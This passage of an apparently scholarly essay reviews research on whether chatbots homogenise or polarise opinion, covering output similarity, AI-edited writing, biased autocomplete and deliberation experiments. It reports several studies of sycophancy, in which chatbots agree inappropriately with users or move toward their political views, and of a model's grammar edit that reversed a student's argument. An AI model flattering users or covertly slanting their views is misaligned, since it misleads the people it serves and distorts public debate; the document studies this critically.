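| Each person's own view | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 | 1.5, 3.5, 5, 6.5, 8.5 | 2.4 |

In the second row, the chatbot takes each user's side, but the residents' opinions still move closer together because its position is more moderate than theirs. In the third row, it agrees with them and their opinions stay the same. Opinions move apart only if the chatbot moves people to a more extreme view than they started with. One-sided evidence could do this, because a list of arguments for the dam with none against it supports a score of 10 better than a score of 8.

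Personalisation, in which a system adapts its replies to what it knows about a user, can make models agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users. Placing a description of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, while a description of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it was smaller when a long conversation separated the description from the message. Even without a description, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for the most open users, so the people least willing to reconsider would be challenged least often.

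In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different political views and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users did not state their views outright, but the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. The chatbots adapted most to extreme users and recommended different news sources to different sides. By the formula, a chatbot that moves only as far as the user's own view leaves the spread of opinions unchanged. However, some chatbots also encouraged users to act on their views, so they may sometimes draw people further.

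Personalisation could also raise w, the weight people give to the chatbot. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions and found that a chatbot that took a side was more influential when it had access to a user's profile. These discussions also used language models in place of people, so real people may respond differently.

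### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for division among real people in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, a study of 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They measured the change from the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

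Political slant was measured by counting phrases that one party used more than the other in congressional speeches in 2021. Democrats more often said "gun violence", for example, and Republicans "illegal immigrants". Each comment received a score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), and each commenter received a label based on their average score from June to December 2021.

Wang and colleagues could not see who had used AI, so they inferred it from longer comments, more passive verbs, more predictable wording and an AI-text detector's scores. They labelled a comment as AI-assisted if the detector rated it among the 30% least likely to be human-written. This measure is weak because the detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human-written, although nine of the twelve months studied came before ChatGPT's release.

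The release moved liberal-leaning authors an estimated 0.0030 points to the left and conservative-leaning authors 0.0026 to the right. By the same estimate, this would take a median author into the most extreme 30% of their side. The shift is small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but it changes an author's rank this much because most comments score close to zero.

The effect was about four times as large among less active users, whose comments also showed more signs of AI use. Replies labelled AI-assisted moved further towards the stance of the comment they answered. People on the forum mostly reply to their own side, so Wang and colleagues attribute the division to the AI's sycophancy.

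Their published estimates also allow another explanation. Combining them gives each group's average slant relative to the autumn of 2021, with positive numbers meaning more conservative:

| Authors | Sept–Nov 2021 | Dec 2021–Feb 2022 | Sept–Nov 2022 | Dec 2022–Feb 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative-leaning | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

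Neither group became noticeably more partisan after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a departure from the earlier pattern, not an absolute divergence.

The earlier movement may result from how the study labelled authors. Someone who happened to write "gun violence" a few times in the autumn of 2021 would count as liberal, and would probably return to their usual vocabulary afterwards. This regression to the mean should be strongest among people who post rarely, because chance has more influence on a small number of comments, and among those who first looked most extreme. The estimated effect was largest in these two groups.

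Wang and colleagues ran falsification tests using false release dates for ChatGPT: a year earlier, six months earlier and the day of the November 2022 midterm elections. They found no sign of an existing trend towards division. But the results also fit the labelling explanation. Both groups began to look more partisan at the end of May 2021, when the labelling period started, and less so once it ended. There was almost no such change in the winter of 2020–21, so this was not a regular seasonal pattern. Labelling authors by comments written before the study period would be a better test.

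The study's finding about tone avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues did not label authors by tone. After ChatGPT's release, a measure of hostility fell by about 0.004 and a measure of toxicity by about 0.002. Tone improved more among active authors, and it improved even in comments labelled human. The improvement was tiny, less than 1% of a standard deviation for toxicity, and the end of the election campaign may have contributed. Wang and colleagues stress that the study measures what people post rather than what they believe.

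### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, that randomly assigned some people to a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their views, one told to question them, or one given no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments added other models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

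In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought them unbiased. In the third experiment, some chatbots presented facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation made people enjoy the chatbots more. This fits the formula, in which one-sided evidence changes a person's opinion but agreement alone does not.

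However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes in this research. They also tested 102 other models and found no increase in sycophancy over time. Participants in their experiment rated an especially sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may therefore prefer agreement to opposition but not want ever more of it, which would give companies little reason to make chatbots more flattering.

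Other results are mixed. Sun and Wang, whose work Conlon and Schwardmann summarise, found that agreement from a chatbot could raise people's trust in AI but left their attitudes to self-driving cars largely unchanged. Luettgau and colleagues detected no effect of sycophancy on political knowledge. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own study, participants' views converged despite sycophancy.

In a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found that sycophancy changed attitudes, but slanted information had a larger effect. People who already knew about the system were less affected by both. Slanted information can unite people if everyone gets the same slant, but it divides them if each person's slant matches their existing views.

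The same message could push people apart if they respond to it differently. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political stance. Moderates seemed easier to persuade, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The evidence for this difference is exploratory and comes from reading the conversations.

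A chatbot can also bring people's views closer together if instructed to. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a trial by Walter in which a six-minute conversation with a chatbot about American support for Ukraine reduced ideological polarisation. The effect was weaker a month later and appeared only in some participants. Whether AI divides people therefore depends partly on how companies design it.

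### Personalisation as pseudo-individualisation

A defender of the culture-industry thesis could accept that chatbots give people different answers and still call the variety pseudo-individualisation. On this view, a chatbot sorts people by their politics much as the film studios sorted customers by income. It gives liberals and conservatives different conclusions, but it gives everyone in the same camp much the same arguments and treats all users as customers who want affirmation.

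In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) attribute both echo chambers and uniform output to presenting AI as a single authoritative voice. They propose showing users several personas at once. Adorno would probably have doubted this remedy, because the personas would usually run on the same model.

Two camps can move further apart while the people within each camp become more alike. Suppose the dam chatbot has only two standard answers, and pulls both doubters towards 1 and both supporters towards 9, while the person at 5 stays put. With w = 0.25, the scores become 1.75, 3.25, 5, 6.75 and 8.25. The standard deviation of the whole group rises from 2 to 2.3, but the gap between the two doubters shrinks from 2 to 1.5, as does the gap between the two supporters.

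The evidence does not settle whether chatbots work like this. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, which supports the idea that the variety is superficial. But the chatbots also recommended different news sources, and people who read different papers will learn different things. The effect of one-sided facts in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment also counts against the idea.

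Researchers could learn more by applying Adorno's substitution test to people who take the same side for different reasons. A farmer might oppose the dam because it would flood her fields, and an angler because it would block the salmon. The defender would be right if the chatbot's replies to them were interchangeable, but the personalisation would be real if the reply to the farmer dealt with drainage and compensation and was useless to the angler.

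Researchers could also follow the two camps over time. The defender's reply would be false if AI users within a camp came to differ from one another more than similar non-users did, in both their scores and their reasons, and if they proposed a wider range of alternatives when working alone. A defender who still called that variety superficial would need to explain what real variety would look like.

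## How uniform AI-mediated content is

The four positions differ first in their assumptions about the content. The culture-industry thesis requires AI-mediated content to be standardised, while those who expect AI to divide people assume that the content differs between users. If opinions converge because people see the same evidence, answers should be uniform where the facts are known and varied elsewhere. The audience view is compatible with almost any degree of uniformity.

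### What a similarity score means

Two replies can make the same point in different words, so counting identical replies would miss most of the likeness between them. Researchers usually compare sentence embeddings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two arrows, a and b:

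similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum you get from multiplying the two lists number by number, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. If each text had two numbers instead of hundreds, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) would both have length 5 and would score 24/25, or 0.96. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and would score 0.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to more than 70 language models. Its 100 test requests were chosen from about 26,000 open-ended ones, meaning requests with many good answers, collected from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. For the 25 models the paper describes in detail, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different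 models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

Some answers overlapped word for word. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases. The best-known example comes from a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers from 25 models, and most clustered around "time is a river", with a smaller group around "time is a weaver".

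A similarity score of 0.8, on a scale that ends at 1, means little without a baseline. Suppose 50 residents each write a paragraph on what the council should do about the dam. The paragraphs would all be in English, of similar length and about floods, money and the river, so they would score as fairly similar even if half the residents wanted the dam strengthened and half wanted it removed. The chatbots' answers should be judged by how much more alike they are than paragraphs like these. Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of answers from their whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offered this only as a guide to the scale, since most such pairs respond to different requests.

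### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a baseline closer to the residents' paragraphs. Using answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, they looked for pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways. A language model read the answers and labelled the idea in each, and separately a clustering program grouped answers by their embeddings. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second, and many scored above 0.8:

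| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety. The ordinary settings gave figures at least as high. This row is the right one to compare with the other two because it counts single pairs, while the better-known figure of 79% counts averages over 50 answers.

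Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same request. Some remains beyond that, since their pairs passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline might be too strict because it consists of models' answers. Any style the models share would raise the baseline and make the remaining effect look smaller.

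Determining how much of the similarity is peculiar to AI requires people's answers to the same requests, which Jiang and colleagues did not collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three requests, but left out the results because they suspected that AI had written most of what their paid participants submitted.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the example about time. Of the 12 topics they tried, time drew the least varied answers from individual models, so it was a favourable choice. In the original answers they examined, the river appeared in 90.2% and the weaver in only 3.3%, so the weaver hardly counts as a second cluster and the river dominated even more than the original description suggests. The river also appeared in 80.5% of 750 new answers they collected from 15 more recent models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing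 a human habit, but without human answers nobody can tell whether they exaggerate it.

To describe such lopsided distributions, researchers often use the effective number of answers:

effective number = e^(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of each distinct answer, and Σ means the sum over all distinct answers. If a chatbot gives four arguments about the dam equally often, the effective number is 4. If it gives one of them 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the number falls to 1.8, although all four still appear. The effective number was 1.86 for Schaeffer and colleagues' models, counting only the answers that committed to a single metaphor for time.

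Jiang and colleagues had concluded that developers would need to change how they train models to restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, rewording the request. Asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés, or telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, spread the embeddings out. The most common idea on a topic fell from 48% of the answers that could be sorted by idea to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the rewordings also produced more answers that the labelling model could not sort. Rewording thus made the most common idea less frequent without clearly adding new ones, and it helps only users who think to ask for variety.

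### Models compared with people

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) supplies part of the missing human comparison. Parikh sent 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", asking for a one-word reply and repeating each request eight times. One-word answers can be checked for exact matches, so the study needed no embeddings or similarity scores. Oaks made up 95% of the trees named, and hammers made up 95% of the tools. When the request was simply to pick a word, 46% of answers were "serendipity".

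The one-word requirement did not cause this, because oak still led 95% of the time when Parikh dropped that requirement. The models also weren't just choosing common words. If they had picked among the same answers in proportion to how often people write them, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with a published survey from around 2004, in which American students listed as many examples as they could. On average, the most common first answer made up 36% of the students' replies, while the models' most common answer made up 69% of theirs. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was "a country", where two-thirds of the students named their own. Among students asked for a tree, only 31% put oak first. The models also almost never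 gave the students' second most common answer. When asked for a fruit, 14% of students thought first of an orange, but only 3 of 828 model answers did.

Across the 14 categories with complete figures for people, and counting each model once, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The comparison is rough because the students made lists and the models gave single words, but it probably understates the gap, since a group more varied than American undergraduates would give a wider range of answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises work by Wenger and Kenett, who likewise found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured.

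On requests like these, a second chatbot is therefore a poor check on the first. But agreement about trees and tools may not extend to politics or other questions on which people have reasons to differ. Of Parikh's 96 categories, "a virtue" had the least dominant top answer, with honesty making up just 23% of answers.

### The same substance in different words

Embedding scores also match human judgement only moderately well. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of chatbot replies for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the replies sentence by sentence. Embedding scores hardly reflected form, such as length or the use of lists. One pair scored 0.85 by embedding, but the raters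 gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

They then compared 18 recent models on 25 separate measures, asking of each how much difference it makes to switch from one model to another:

N = (distance between unrelated replies − distance between models) / (distance between unrelated replies − distance within one model)

N measures how similar different models' replies are, on a scale where 1 means that a reply from a different model differs no more than a second reply from the same model, and 0 means that it differs as much as a reply picked at random. For whole-reply embeddings, the distance was 0.895 for a random reply, 0.176 for a reply from a different model and 0.101 for a second reply from the same model, so N is (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91. N was 0.81 for sentence-by-sentence matching, between 0.34 and 0.51 for overlap in wording, and only 0.12 for the way replies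 open.

Models give much the same content in different words and styles. This is close to what Adorno meant by pseudo-individualisation, since a user who moves from one company's chatbot to another's will notice a new tone more readily than a new argument. The resemblance is only partial, because Adorno thought the variety was there to sell the product, and nobody has shown that companies give their models different ways of opening a reply for that reason.

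The trend over time depends on the measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues followed five families of openly available models from 2024 to 2026. Each model's replies became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Between models, the embedding distance between whole replies fell by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by almost 10%, and models grew less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed. The models differed in size as well as age, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. If models continue to diverge in detail, researchers will find it easier to detect a company's influence by comparing its users with a rival's, as with the two dam chatbots.

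All these studies send identical requests that include no information about the user. Real users phrase questions differently, and a chatbot may have details about them, so they will receive more varied answers than these studies suggest.

### Chatbots and web search

For questions of fact and public affairs, the natural comparison is between a chatbot and the search engine it replaces. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons, historical events and public figures from 12 countries. Wright and colleagues put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025. They used a language model to break the 1.7 million replies into about 70 million claims, and a program to group claims that implied each other. They then calculated the effective number of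 claims for each topic with the formula above.

A sample that misses many rare claims makes a varied source look less varied than it is, so the researchers estimated how much of its source each sample covered and trimmed the samples to equal coverage. They could not fully do this for search, which had lower coverage, so the gap they report is a minimum.

GPT-5, the most varied system, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, about 16% fewer than the average of 3,110 for the first 40 or so pages that Google returned. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly reported GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, when 18.7% is how much higher Google's average was than GPT-5's.

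The gap has been shrinking. Newer releases made a wider range of claims than older ones in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, and the largest single-generation gains came with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Systems that searched the web before replying made many more distinct claims than systems that relied on their training. Searching helped more on American topics than on most others because it returned more varied pages about the United States. Smaller models also made a wider range of claims than larger ones.

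This appears to conflict with the finding that newer models repeat themselves more, but the two studies measured different things. Qiu, Hu and colleagues repeated the same request, whereas Wright and colleagues varied the wording 200 times. A newer model could answer one question more consistently and still give more varied answers when people ask it in different ways. The second measure is more realistic for a population of users, because residents will word their questions about the dam differently.

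Wright and colleagues did not measure what one person reads, either from chatbots or on the web. Hardly anyone opens 40 pages. If most searchers click on the first two results, they may see a narrower range of claims than the total suggests, perhaps no wider than chatbot users see. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of the smaller models' variety could be error, and Wright and colleagues accept that diversity has to be considered alongside accuracy. They found that chatbots offer less variety than the web, though the margin is modest for the best system. Adorno and Horkheimer described studios that supplied nearly everything their audiences saw, and a 16% gap is far from that.

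### When AI edits people's own writing

People also use AI to rewrite their own texts, and the evidence here is strongest for style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) collected stories from a Reddit writing forum, local news articles and computer-science abstracts, going back to 2018. They scored each text on five features of complexity, such as vocabulary richness and the distance between grammatically linked words, and then calculated how much the texts from each month varied on these features.

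After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variation fell in all three collections. Among abstracts it was already falling, and the decline became more than twice as fast. In local news it dropped suddenly and then fell slowly, while among the stories it fell gradually, with no immediate change. The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in one month helped to predict variation one to 20 months later. It did for abstracts, at gaps of five to eight months, but not for local news. For the stories it did so only at a gap of 14 months, and one positive result in 20 tests is about what chance would produce.

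The mix of writers may also have changed over these years, so the second half of the project is more convincing. The published version, which Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises, covers more than 880,000 texts. In the second half, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote thousands of texts by people, so the writers stayed the same and only the editing differed. Rewriting cut the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%, which is a fall of 11–29% in the standard deviation. Under the shared-target rule, the models would produce this fall by moving every text between a tenth and three-tenths of the way to a common style.

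The rewritten texts largely kept their meaning, with similarity scores above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Programs that guess an author's personal characteristics from their prose were six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts. The models that did the rewriting are several generations old, and newer ones may treat an author's style differently.

Writers can lose their individual style without losing their opinions, as in the example of the letters for and against a bypass. None of the five features measures what a writer is arguing for, and judges and scientists follow strict writing conventions but still disagree about the law and the evidence. Uniform style can still harm debate. A councillor who receives 30 letters in the same polished prose may take them for an organised campaign and give them less weight than 30 letters that sound like different people.

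Other evidence suggests that AI editing can alter the argument too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and then revised in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models and compared the models' revisions with the students'. The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were larger and went mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar.

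One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded in the same sentence that America was not ready for self-driving cars. A Claude Haiku model, asked for a grammar edit, changed the phrase to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the reason now supported the opposite view. The two phrases share a topic and most of their grammar, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that an edit kept the meaning.

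Abdulhai and colleagues base their claim that the argument changed mainly on such examples and on maps of embeddings. The maps are hard to interpret because embeddings reflect grammar as well as meaning, and the models changed the grammar a lot. In these essays, the shared shift was towards favouring the technology.

The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot, and the other 45 wrote alone. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people who wrote alone. The rest let it write much of the text, and their share of neutral essays, which took neither side, was 69% higher than among the people who wrote alone. These heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as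 satisfied with them as everyone else.

Access to the chatbot was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let the chatbot write, and they would have written more neutral essays anyway. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 would remove that problem. The essays also may not reflect what people think, so they don't show whether users' attitudes changed.

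The third part of the project examines peer review by experts at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference. A detection program classified 21% of the 2026 reviews as AI-written. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the reviews of about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by AI. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher. They also placed less emphasis on whether a paper was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce the results and apply the method on a larger scale.

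Of the evidence here, this comes closest to what Adorno and Horkheimer called schematising. The AI reviews could disagree about the merits of every paper and still apply the same criteria, and a conference that relied on them would come to reward a different kind of research. However, the detector may make mistakes, and reviewers who have AI write their reviews may already care less about clarity.

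### Why models resemble one another

Rival companies build their models in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* attributes the similarity between models to similar designs, the common task of predicting the next word, and overlapping methods of later training. Jiang and colleagues add that companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, but the companies keep these details secret. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from open models, whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training.

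Parikh tested one of these, OLMo 3.1 32B, at four stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), train it on preferences between replies, and finally reward it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check.

| Stage of training | Answers that match the favourite of the 105 models | Answers of "serendipity" when asked to pick a word |
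|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 14% |
| After training on preferences | 58% | 7% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 57% | 2% |

The biggest increase in uniformity comes with supervised fine-tuning, partly because the model learns to answer questions. Base models already preferred common answers. They ranked the other models' favourite first among the likely candidates in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning seems to make the model settle on an answer that its original training text already favoured.

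Preference training appears to matter more for longer replies. Qiu, Hu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with another open model, Tülu 3, and found that the distance between the two models' replies fell by about a third during preference training, from 0.252 to 0.172. The formula for sycophancy applies to anything raters like, so it could explain this drop. If a model compares time to a river in half its answers, and raters prefer the river to other metaphors 60% of the time, training with β = 5 raises the river's share to 88%. Consistent with this, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports Padmakumar and He's finding that people wrote less diverse essays with help from a preference-trained model than with help from a base model.

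Training on other models' output could spread one model's habits to the rest, much as Adorno thought songwriters spread a pattern by imitating each hit. The word "serendipity" is a small clue. It appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples that OLMo's developers used for fine-tuning, but some of these examples feature an invented tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often. Parikh presents this only as a correlation.

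Content can also lose variety without any further training when it passes repeatedly through AI systems. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau linked a program that draws pictures from captions to one that writes captions for pictures, and ran them in a loop. Elgammal (2026) recounts in *‘Visual elevator music’* that a prompt about a prime minister struggling to sell a peace deal ended as a picture of an empty, well-furnished room. Other prompts drifted towards cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. Elgammal points out that people would lose detail in such a relay too, and few users let systems run like this with nobody choosing among the results.

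None of these causes determines how uniform a model must be. The Chinese company DeepSeek built two of its models, V3-0324 and the newer V3.2, on the same base, but V3.2's answers to Parikh's requests were on average about three times less likely to match what other models say. Most of that difference came from V3.2 sampling more widely. When Parikh set both models to give only their most likely answer, V3.2's answers were only about one and a half times less likely to match.

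## Whether users' opinions draw closer after exposure

Uniform answers can make opinions alike only if they influence what people think. Three large experiments from 2026 tested whether they do, and the results seem to conflict. Writing assistants with a built-in bias shifted people's attitudes towards that bias. Conversations with ordinary chatbots left people's opinions on public policy slightly further apart. A chatbot that tended to support its users' existing leanings nevertheless brought the decisions of opposing groups closer together. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things, such as the mean shift, the total spread or the gap between groups.

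### Writing with a biased assistant

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. Across the two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays, some of them with a tool the researchers had deliberately biased.

In the first experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second saw GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third wrote without the tool but first read a list of the AI's arguments.

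On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the tool, so information alone does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that people may adjust their attitude to match what they have written, infer their attitude from it, or think of the AI's arguments more readily. The third explanation seems to best fit the people who rejected every suggestion, since they had not written the AI's words, but the experiments could not separate the three.

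The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. The attitudes of people who received them moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not.

Most participants did not notice the bias. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a 2023 forerunner of this study by Jakesch and colleagues, most participants also missed the bias, and a second topic gave the same result, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

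Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. However, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning did help when people talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The difference may be that someone in an argument knows whom to be wary of, while autocomplete offers to finish the writer's own sentence. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete projects, told AIhub that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

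Williams-Ceci and colleagues write that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position". This means the average attitude moved closer to the AI's, which does not show that people's attitudes moved closer to one another. A narrower spread could also come from the scale alone, since people already at 5, the top score, cannot move any higher.

The second experiment's design could show whether people's opinions drew closer together. If the assistant moved people towards its own position, those who began furthest from it should have changed the most. But extreme answers also tend to drift towards the middle when researchers ask the same question again, so this pattern would need to be stronger among people who used the tool than in the control group.

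The experiments show the kind of influence that the culture-industry thesis requires. A single AI gave everyone on a topic the same slant, people's opinions moved towards it, and most people thought the AI was balanced. Naaman told Science News that AI could homogenise people's thoughts as well as their words. But their opinions will draw closer only if the AI shifts people who disagree with it more than people who already agree.

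### Chatbots and human deliberation

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) directly measured the spread of users' opinions and compared it with what happens when people discuss politics with each other. They used the deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, as their benchmark. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their views again.

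Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. Some concerned national policy, such as a wealth tax or photo identification for voters, and others how chatbots should behave. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talk to a chatbot, and rate the proposals again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, while the rest talked about travel. Each person talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

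The policy conversations lasted 10 minutes on average. People's ratings of the national proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points, up or down, and their ratings of the chatbot proposals by 1.30. Opinion on each proposal tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and there was no sign of this among people who had discussed travel. The effect on disagreement was different:

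| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | After chatbot conversations | After deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, national policy | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Standard deviation, chatbot policy | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The rise in the standard deviation is small, like an increase from 2 to about 2.1 for the five residents who disagree about the dam. The increase after the conversations was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). If discussing policy had no effect on the spread, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment is weak evidence that chatbots push opinions apart. It is better evidence that they did not have the effect that the human discussions had, although the polls also differed in their participants, dates and briefing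 materials.

The six models had very similar effects. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant difference between them on 11 of the 12 topics. The difference on the remaining topic, US emissions targets, was not significant after correcting for the number of topics tested. Participants still had clear preferences, which Adorno might have seen as a choice between brands with the same effect. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities.

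Users' opinions did not converge, although the models shifted the average opinion in similar ways. People on the whole moved in the same direction, but individuals moved by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions. The first prediction drawn from the culture-industry thesis is that people converge on what a common supplier provides, but having similar suppliers is not enough for that to happen.

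Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that sycophancy prevented the convergence seen in the deliberative polls, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. Another possibility is that people who know little about a proposal rate it near 5 at first, and a conversation helps them choose a side. If two such people moved to 3 and 7, the spread would rise although neither had become extreme.

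### Closer decisions after slanted advice

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's decisions converged after they consulted a sycophantic chatbot. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger a small or a substantial share of $3. Compared with people who made the same decisions without a chat, those who leaned towards the higher option ended 0.11 standard deviations lower, and those who leaned towards the lower option ended 0.10 higher. Together, these shifts narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations.

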